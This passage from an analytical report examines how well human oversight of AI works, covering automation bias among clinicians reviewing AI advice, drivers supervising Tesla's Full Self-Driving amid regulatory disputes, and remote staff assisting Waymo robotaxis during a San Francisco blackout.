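A doctor who checks 50 outputs from a system that is wrong 2% of the time will find one error on average, and the other 49 checks will seem like wasted effort, so the learned carelessness mentioned earlier is easy to understand. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

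Even an attentive reviewer may miss an AI's error, because seeing the AI's answer first can pull the reviewer's own judgment towards it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found it among pathology experts using AI, though experience and self-assurance seemed to reduce it.

A persuasive explanation makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students choose medication for 15 written cases. The students first divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, and divided the points again. Some received only the recommendation, and others also got an explanation. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because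 the AI was usually right, the net benefit was about 3 points. But the explanations did not help students catch errors, since the model wrote equally fluent reasons for good and bad advice. The most competent students who had also been suitably unsure of their answers lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong.

Citations can have a similar effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, then gave a final answer. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their answer 23 times out of 25 if they thought no source supported the AI, but only 8 times out of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and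 physicians already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously. Still, conscientious reviewers are supposed to check references, and physicians who did so here often made the wrong decision anyway.

Finally, disagreeing with an AI takes time, because the physician has to work out the right answer, and time pressure can make reliance on an AI worse. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Participants abandoned correct estimates after wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make participants rely more heavily on the wrong advice and make larger mistakes.

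Doctors also risk more blame for wrongly overriding an AI than for wrongly accepting its recommendation, because when they accept it they can point to the system. The experiments mostly leave out this risk, since participants could override the AI without explaining themselves to a manager or risking a lawsuit. Doctors reviewing AI recommendations at work may therefore be more reluctant to disagree than these results suggest.

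### When review does more good than harm

Even a reviewer who catches many errors can make the results worse, because she may also replace right answers with wrong ones. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she spoils. Without review, the share of right answers is 1 − *e*. Review adds *e* × *d* and takes away (1 − *e*) × *f*, so it helps only if

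*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, she introduces 45 errors among the 900 right answers, so she must correct more than 45 of the AI's 100 errors to improve overall accuracy. The table shows the share of errors she must correct to break even under other assumptions.

| AI's error rate | Reviewer spoils 1% of right answers | Spoils 5% | Spoils 10% |
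|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 9% | 45% | 90% |
| 5% | 19% | 95% | impossible |
| 2% | 49% | impossible | impossible |

A more accurate AI makes the reviewing physician's job harder. She has fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. The AI's accuracy probably also makes her less vigilant, so that she catches a smaller share of its errors.

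Chanda and colleagues published the counts needed to work this out for real physicians. The AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, so *d* was 34%. It was right in the other 644, and physicians ended up wrong in 67 of them, so *f* was 10%. To break even, they would have had to catch 67 of the 92 errors, or 73%. The AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, and the physicians using it were right 82.6% of the time. Unaided, the physicians were right only 70.8% of the time, so using the AI made them much more accurate, but their review left the final decisions less accurate than the AI's own.

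That AI ran on Llama 4, an open-weight model. On a larger set of dermatology questions, the same system running on GPT-5 was right 93% of the time. If physicians still changed 10% of right answers to wrong ones, they could not improve on that model even if they caught all its errors.

In 61 of the 67 spoiled answers, the physician had started out wrong and failed to adopt the AI's correct answer, rather than changing a right answer to a wrong one. Other researchers have found the same stubbornness. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds. Most of their mistakes involved one hard-to-recognise form of the disease, and these mistakes persisted after the AI had pointed to the correct diagnosis. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that gave some of its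 50 physicians access to a language model. Physicians with access scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

The meta-analysis mentioned earlier, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), shows how general this pattern is. Across its 106 experiments, humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but considerably better than humans alone. One team in the sample used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying bird pictures, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

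An essay in JAMA, summarised by Medical Economics, concludes that where AI is consistently better than physicians, it will also be better than physicians who use AI, and that physicians' oversight could harm patients. The break-even formula supports this only if all mistakes are equally bad. If missing an AI error does three times as much harm as wrongly changing a correct answer, the reviewer in the example needs to catch only 15% of errors instead of 45%. A reviewer who reliably stops the rare fatal recommendation may be worth having even if she lowers the average score.

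### Reviewers who did catch errors

The best evidence that oversight can work comes from outside medicine. Green's exception, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, evaluated Allegheny County's child welfare tool. After the county introduced the tool in 2016, a technical fault made it show hotline staff some wrong risk scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done.

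Staff used their own judgment alongside the displayed scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15 out of 20, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. When the tool wrongly placed a family in its highest-risk category, staff declined to investigate 43% of the time, even though declining required a supervisor's approval. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high below that category.

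The "true" score was only a prediction, but investigators' later decisions suggest that the staff had judged well. Among investigated families with scores between 11 and 15, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose risk the tool had understated and to 15% of the rest.

These staff had advantages that the physicians in the heart-sound experiment lacked. They heard the caller's account, could look up the family's records, and had been making the same decisions before the tool existed. When the score was wrong, they had other evidence that pointed to the right decision.

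Some physicians have also done better than their AI. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A panel of five experts had rated the possible treatments. Physicians who saw a single treatment recommended by the AI made an optimal choice 56% of the time, compared with the 32% they would have achieved by following every recommendation. Without AI advice, physicians made an optimal choice 47% of the time, and the difference between 47% and 56% could be due to chance.

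The recommendation made physicians more likely to choose exactly that treatment, and this effect was not significantly larger when the recommendation was good. But when it was poor, they often chose something close to it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and these adjustments tended to improve on it. One physician reported thinking longer because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me", so being second-guessed can also make people more careful. However, the physicians were better than the AI at these cases to begin with, and Vaccaro and colleagues would expect a human to help in such cases.

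*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found even less harm. Eight pathologists examined the same cases with and without an AI, and they replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one in only 0.2% of observations. This is reassuring about the combined system, but it doesn't necessarily show that the pathologists were vigilant, because even careless reviewers will rarely adopt an AI's errors if it rarely makes any.

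### Testing the remedies

Researchers have tried many ways to make people rely on AI only when they should. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured this. The interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Nearly all the participants were novices.

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had just completed 20 hours of training on language models and how to evaluate them critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but much of the automation bias clearly remained. *Do as AI say* proposes more specific training, in which doctors practise on cases selected to reveal a system's strengths and weaknesses, but it does not test the idea.

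A related proposal is to tell people the right answer after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that only ten included such feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone, though that estimate was uncertain. No study varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference.

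The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments learned little, even though they saw after every decision whether the patient recovered. But they did not see what would have happened under the other choice. Doctors usually get feedback this limited, often months later.

Cognitive forcing has a better record outside the heart-sound experiment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions, but cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the methods that work best also tend to annoy people. Busy staff may therefore look for ways around them. Even so, Schlicker and colleagues suggest that having doctors judge a case before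 seeing the AI's answer may preserve their diagnostic skills.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference on average. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, some students saw a single recommendation and others saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each. Explanations of wrong advice lowered the first group's scores by 3.1 points and the second group's by 6.6. The researchers think the probabilities left students unsure and a fluent explanation then convinced them.

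Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. An explanation that points to a spot on a scan may meet this condition, but a paragraph of plausible medical reasoning usually won't.

Another possible safeguard is to warn people about a particular fault in the AI. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 laypeople to make parole decisions and showed them charts of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Participants decided more fairly than they did unaided, and performed better than with the AI's recommendations alone. However, the bias figures came from a random number generator, so the study shows that people respond to such warnings but doesn't show whether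 accurate ones can be produced.

AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that human review depends on effective and consistent reviewers, which hospitals cannot take for granted. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes that organisations test reviewers by planting known errors in their work and counting how many they catch. The paper reports no trial of this, and it is unclear whether reviewers who expect planted errors would become more alert or just better at recognising the planted ones.

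Planted errors have already proved useful for measurement, though, since most of the experiments in this section rely on them. A hospital could use them to estimate *d*, and could estimate *f* by including cases where it knows the AI is right. It would need a fair number of cases, because with 50 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 45% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

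## The driver as supervisor: Tesla's Full Self-Driving

A driver supervising Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has to correct the system while the car is moving, whereas a physician reviewing an AI's diagnosis can usually finish thinking before anything happens to the patient. FSD steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns on city streets, relying on cameras to see the road. Tesla's simpler system, Autopilot, keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead. Both are Level 2 on the scale that engineers and regulators use for automated driving, so the driver, who is on the loop rather than in it, must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over.

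The bank and the hospitals in earlier sections could gain trust by mentioning a human. Tesla, by contrast, has attracted buyers by suggesting that its cars barely need a driver, while telling regulators and courts that an attentive driver is always in charge.

### Two accounts of the same car

In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, asked Tesla whether each of 15 public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, implies more capability than FSD has (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). On its website, Tesla wrote that FSD (Supervised) "Drives for You", and added in a footnote in smaller print that drivers must actively supervise it and that it does not make the car autonomous. Elsewhere Tesla called it "effectively point-to-point autonomous transport in your own car". When a driver asked whether he could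 text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Musk also shared a video of a driver who makes espresso, leans back until the steering wheel is out of reach and says, "I think I can even take a nap".

Tesla has presented the driver as a formality for a decade. A 2016 commercial, described in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Companies rarely admit this so openly. It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

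Tesla benefits considerably from the formal requirement that a human driver supervise FSD. Companies that test autonomous cars in California need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). They must report collisions, and for years they also had to report how often a test driver took over from the software. According to Teslarati's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving regulation process to be further examined by California DMV*, the department did not apply its autonomous-vehicle rules to FSD because the system requires a human driver, but the department later began to review that decision.

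The exemption means Tesla does not have to publish how often drivers take over from FSD. Together with a count of crashes, that figure would give a rough idea of how many of FSD's mistakes drivers catch, though drivers also take over for convenience. The exemption makes sense only if drivers supervise the system, and much of Tesla's advertising encouraged them not to.

### The California case

The DMV also licenses car makers and dealers, and it used that power to challenge Tesla's advertising. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) against Tesla's dealer licence is stamped July 2022, although the department's later announcements date its accusations to November 2023. The accusations concerned marketing that began in May 2021. On its website, Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and promised a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in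 the driver's seat". According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not do this then and cannot now. If they could, it would have been hard for Tesla to explain why it needed no permit for autonomous vehicles.

After the DMV filed its accusations, Tesla replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and in November proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The judge found that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through ambiguity, as Electrek reported, and that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

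The DMV adopted the findings on December 16, 2025, but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before its dealer licence would be suspended. On February 17, 2026, the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing, so the dealer suspension did not take effect.

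Tesla had already asked a judge, in a filing dated February 13, to reverse the DMV's order and restore its right to use both names. The court had not yet announced a date when KFI AM 640 reported on the lawsuit in *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute*.

Tesla argues that nobody could buy or use either system without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". It also objects that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor. The second objection has some force, because the case established what Tesla said but not how many drivers believed it. A federal appeals court found a similar gap in the evidence in October 2026, when it broke up a class action by buyers. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the judges found no proof that all the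 buyers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about their cars' hardware.

The first objection is weaker, because a driver can read every warning, understand that she is legally responsible, and still conclude that the car doesn't really need her. The 2016 commercial invited that conclusion. Disclaimers protect Tesla against the charge that it hid the driver's legal duty, but they don't undo the effect of advertising that makes that duty look pointless.

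### What the driver can do

A Tesla driver meets some of the conditions for effective oversight better than most reviewers do. She has causal power because she can brake or take the wheel at any moment, and she has a strong motive to prevent a crash because her own life is at stake. But she has difficulty staying attentive and knowing when the system is about to fail.

To take over, the driver must notice that something is wrong, work out what to do, get her hands or feet into position, and then steer or brake. This will take longer if she is leaning back with a coffee in her hand. If it takes her three seconds at 62 miles an hour, the car travels more than 80 metres before she has any effect on it.

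A driver whose car has handled the same commute for months is particularly at risk of learned carelessness. Improvements to FSD could therefore make her a worse supervisor, even as they reduce how often she has to step in.

By July 2026, FSD's users had driven more than eight billion miles with the system, and NHTSA was still trying to find out how quickly they could respond. The agency asked Tesla for any research on reaction times when drivers have to intervene. It also asked where drivers may put their hands, which activities are acceptable while FSD is on, and how those activities affect a driver's ability to take over.

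Tesla's cars originally checked that drivers were paying attention by sensing their hands on the steering wheel, and later cars also use a cabin camera. In August 2025, Musk wrote that an update would "substantially reduce the need for driver attention", and Tesla also promised fewer of the reminders that drivers call "nags".

In a 2025 email to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, raised concerns about a feature that would recommend FSD to drivers the car presumed were drowsy. She pointed out that Tesla's own manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. Although a drowsy driver may well be safer with FSD than without it for the next few minutes, the feature would recommend the system just when the driver was least able to supervise it, and Tesla bases its claim that FSD is safe to use on that supervision.

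In a 2024 update, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked the company why. Tesla may have had a good reason, since people learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. But this alert matters more than most, because a driver who can see the road clearly may not know that glare has blinded the car's cameras. Monitoring her gaze with a cabin camera doesn't give her that information.

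### The federal investigations

NHTSA's main investigation into FSD concerns poor visibility. It began in October 2024, covering four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. By then it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports about 3.2 million vehicles under investigation.

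According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view was impaired. The agency was worried because, in the crashes it reviewed, that software either failed to detect common conditions such as glare or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

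Tesla started work on an improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It also described limits in its data and labelling that NHTSA believed could have led the company to report too few crashes.

In its July 2026 request, NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or may not have known "that they were responsible for intervention". If some of them did not know they were responsible for intervening, Tesla's claim of human control relied on people who were unaware that they were supposed to be in control. The agency has not established this, and the drivers may only have been distracted.

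Nine crashes is a small number for so many cars, and an engineering analysis is not a finding of a defect. But the low number is weak evidence that drivers are a reliable safeguard, because on most trips FSD makes no dangerous mistake for them to catch. In the nine crashes, it made one and the driver did not prevent the collision. To judge the drivers, NHTSA would also need to know how often they prevented a crash after FSD made such a mistake.

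Tesla was due to answer all 24 questions by August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those about the details of each crash and about how FSD keeps drivers ready to intervene. Another of the eight concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA thinks may show what the company understood about the limits of relying on cameras. The questions about reaction times and about the 15 public statements kept the August deadline.

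NHTSA opened a second investigation in October 2025, this one into FSD breaking traffic laws. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) covers about 2.88 million vehicles and includes cases of cars driving through red lights. Electrek (2026) reports that the agency had linked 58 incidents to FSD at the start and 80 by December, and that it repeatedly extended Tesla's deadline for answering questions. Tesla says it has told drivers many times to be ready to intervene. Newsday reports that, according to regulators, many drivers in accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. If a car enters a junction against a red light without warning, being ready is of limited use to the driver unless she was already watching the light.

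### What the public can find out

Car makers must tell NHTSA about crashes in which a Level 2 system was active within 30 seconds of impact. Tesla's reports show that a system was on, but little about what it did. In March 2026, a Tesla turning left in Batavia, Illinois, hit an oncoming pickup truck, and a passenger in the Tesla died. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, matched the crash to a filing. The filing listed the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car as turning left at 24 miles an hour, and confirmed that Tesla had video and other data from the crash. Tesla had blacked out the description of what happened, the software version, and whether the road was one on which the system was meant to operate, calling all three confidential business information.

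Lambert infers that the car was using FSD, because Autopilot does not make such turns, but acknowledges that this doesn't make FSD the cause. Reporters have found similar redactions in other cases. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, covers a crash that killed a man, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report further deaths. Two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, complained to NHTSA in June 2026 that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts such details. In their letter, they note that the agency appears to have the power to reject claims of confidentiality (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Knowing the software version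 could conceivably help a competitor, but it is harder to see how knowing whether FSD was meant to work on a particular road would.

Tesla does publish figures that favour it. Its finance chief reportedly said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Musk displayed a chart claiming "85% less crashes", which works out at nearly seven times safer. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, the senators list several problems with the method:

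- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, then compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which include many milder ones. If only half of towed cars had deployed their airbags, two equally safe fleets would look as if one was twice as safe as the other.
- It compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks many modern safety features.
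- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30. A driver who grabs the wheel six seconds before a crash to escape FSD's mistake would drop out of Tesla's count.
- Its data arrive over the car's own communication system, which a severe crash can destroy.

All four would make FSD look safer than it is, though nobody outside Tesla can say by how much. Tesla's driver-assistance systems had been involved in more than 2,800 reported crashes by January 2026, against 108 for General Motors. These counts don't show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous, because NHTSA does not collect the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

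Even a perfectly calculated crash rate would measure FSD and its driver together, because the software's record improves whenever a driver prevents a crash. A low rate could be good evidence that supervised driving is safe, but it would not show that a driver can safely answer texts, because the drivers who produced the record may have been paying attention.

### Selling supervision to people who struggle to drive

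Tesla has also promoted FSD to older people. In July 2026, it posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old in San Diego, using FSD to run errands and visit her family. "I don't have to wait for someone", she says. Musk has said that the technology "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". In November, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) contrasted the video with Tesla's warning that no FSD feature can replace an attentive person at the wheel.

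Brian White, a lawyer who handles crash cases, told Osmonbekov that the people who would benefit most from a self-driving car "are often the ones least able to supervise one". Lawyers who sue over crashes are not neutral, but his general point is hard to dispute. Supervising FSD requires good sight and quick reactions. A University of Iowa study found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals, possibly because of poorer sight or slower reactions.

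None of this shows that Lois is a poor driver, and an older person who would drive anyway may be safer with FSD's help. But her remark suggests that she might otherwise wait for a relative to drive her. If so, the video presents FSD as a substitute for a capable driver, even though the fine print requires Lois to be a capable driver herself.

### Who takes the blame

Tesla insists that the driver is always responsible. This seems designed to make her what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system she may barely control. Courts have not entirely accepted Tesla's position.

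In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. While he bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a jury awarded $243 million against Tesla. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

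The jury nevertheless found McGee primarily responsible. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses this finding in arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify the $200 million in punitive damages. Business groups want the appeals court to throw out the whole verdict, which they say would make car makers liable for leaving out features that are not industry standard. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with briefs filed in July. If Tesla wins only on punitive damages, it will still owe about $43 million.

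McGee is an awkward example of a moral crumple zone, because he had real control and stopped using it. He could have left the phone on the floor. The verdict does show that a driver's fault does not necessarily excuse the company that encouraged him to rely on its system. But it is only one verdict, and many disputes never reach one. Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026), which left the division of fault undecided.

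Sometimes the driver really is in control and can make things worse by overriding the system. A Tesla crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system, so it would be a mistake to blame the software for that acceleration. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* identifies the system as Autopilot, while Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls it FSD.

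The Batavia crash is closer to what Elish had in mind. In September 2026, a county prosecutor was considering whether to charge anyone over the passenger's death. The prosecutor may be able to obtain Tesla's data, but the public filing does not show whether the driver or the software made the turn. If the software did, the driver could face charges for failing to stop it in the middle of a junction.

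## Remote staff behind driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take the wheel, but the company that runs it employs remote staff to help when the car gets stuck. These staff mostly wait for a car to contact them, whereas owners of private Teslas must supervise the whole trip. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading American service. Tesla has run a smaller one in Austin, Texas, since June 2025.

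Driverless taxi companies want passengers to believe that the car drives itself and officials to know that a person can help when it can't. Most reconcile the two by saying that remote staff give the car advice but it still makes the driving decisions.

### Advice or driving

In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the software keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates. An assisted car facing a blocked lane might stop and propose a way around, which the assistant approves or replaces with another. The software then checks that the path is clear before the car moves. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, compares its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truckers.

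Waymo says it uses only remote assistance. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, it wrote that its agents answer a request, usually within seconds, and then return to a pool rather than watching over particular cars. Waymo has also built a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of the letter, nobody had used it outside training.

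Tesla's staff have more power. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. Tesla told Markey that they can take over only at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive at up to 10. Tesla says it uses remote driving rarely, and only to move a car out of a bad position.

The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance affects what a company can reasonably ask of its staff. A remote driver needs a nearly instant connection and must watch the road continuously. If a remote assistant is slow to respond, the car usually stands still. A company that offers only assistance can therefore defend having one person serve dozens of cars, even from another continent.

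### What regulators accept

Waymo classes its cars as Level 4, meaning that within set areas and conditions the system handles all the driving and can stop safely by itself if something fails. A service that needed remote drivers to keep it safe would not be Level 4.

According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, no federal standard governs remote assistance. However, the federal regulator NHTSA gave the robotaxi company Zoox an exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

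Waymo also points to a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, which examined whether its agents' work counted as assistance rather than driving. The auditors found that Waymo's practices conformed to guidance from an industry consortium. Aurora, a member of the consortium, says it "led the charge" to define the terms. Such an audit is useful evidence about what the agents may do and how Waymo trains them, but it doesn't establish that there will be enough agents when unusually many cars need help.

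### About 70 people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed under questioning from Markey at a Senate hearing on February 4, 2026, that some of the company's remote staff work overseas. Peña said "they provide guidance" and the car "is always in charge of the dynamic driving task", according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*.

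Two weeks later, in *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo said that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly one agent for every 43 cars, although some of the cars will be parked. About half the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad.

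Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff help the cars, and all seven refused to tell him. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. It also called the number of requests immaterial, saying its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

The published figures don't show whether Waymo's cars need remote help constantly or hardly at all. The cars drive about four million miles a week, which with 70 agents on duty is about 340 miles an hour for each agent. If a request takes 30 seconds, agents working without pause could handle one every three miles. If requests came only once every 100 miles, each agent would be busy for less than two minutes an hour.

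A former Waymo operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene around 30 times a day. Markey's office contrasts this with the 21 disengagements Waymo reported for more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The operator and the company may have been counting different things, and the cars have changed since.

Markey's report emphasises the slower connection to the Philippines. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has identified how long a delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second matters little if the agent then needs several seconds to answer, and even less if every agent is busy. The report's complaint about licences is stronger. Waymo's overseas agents need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one, so they depend on Waymo's training to learn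 American road rules.

### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new.

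The first lights failed around noon but caused the cars little trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, and the agents fell behind. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm.

At a conference with the state's utilities regulator in January, Waymo treated the number of stoppages as confidential, but it released the figures in a filing three weeks later. According to Waymo (2026), 829 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog.

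The delays also obstructed people who weren't using the service. At a city hearing in March, officials played video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymos, as Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The city's emergency department had called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo's filing mentions two cars that first responders moved by hand, but the department's director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told the hearing that city crews had to move many cars.

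Arithmetic shows how a well-staffed service can get into this state. Suppose that 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every two hours. On average, about eight workers are busy, and a staff of 15 would rarely keep a car waiting. If each car instead needs a minute of help every five minutes, the requests would keep 200 workers busy. The table shows what happens if only 70 are on duty and cars stand still until they get an answer. The numbers are illustrative and are not Waymo's.

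| Each car needs a minute of help every | Workers needed | Cars standing still with 70 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 33 | 33 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 370 |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 720 |

In the last row, a car drives for four minutes, waits about nine minutes for a worker and then gets a minute of help. On an ordinary day, cars run into trouble independently, one at roadworks and another behind a parked lorry, so their requests spread out and a small staff can handle them. A blackout causes hundreds of cars to request help with the same problem at once.

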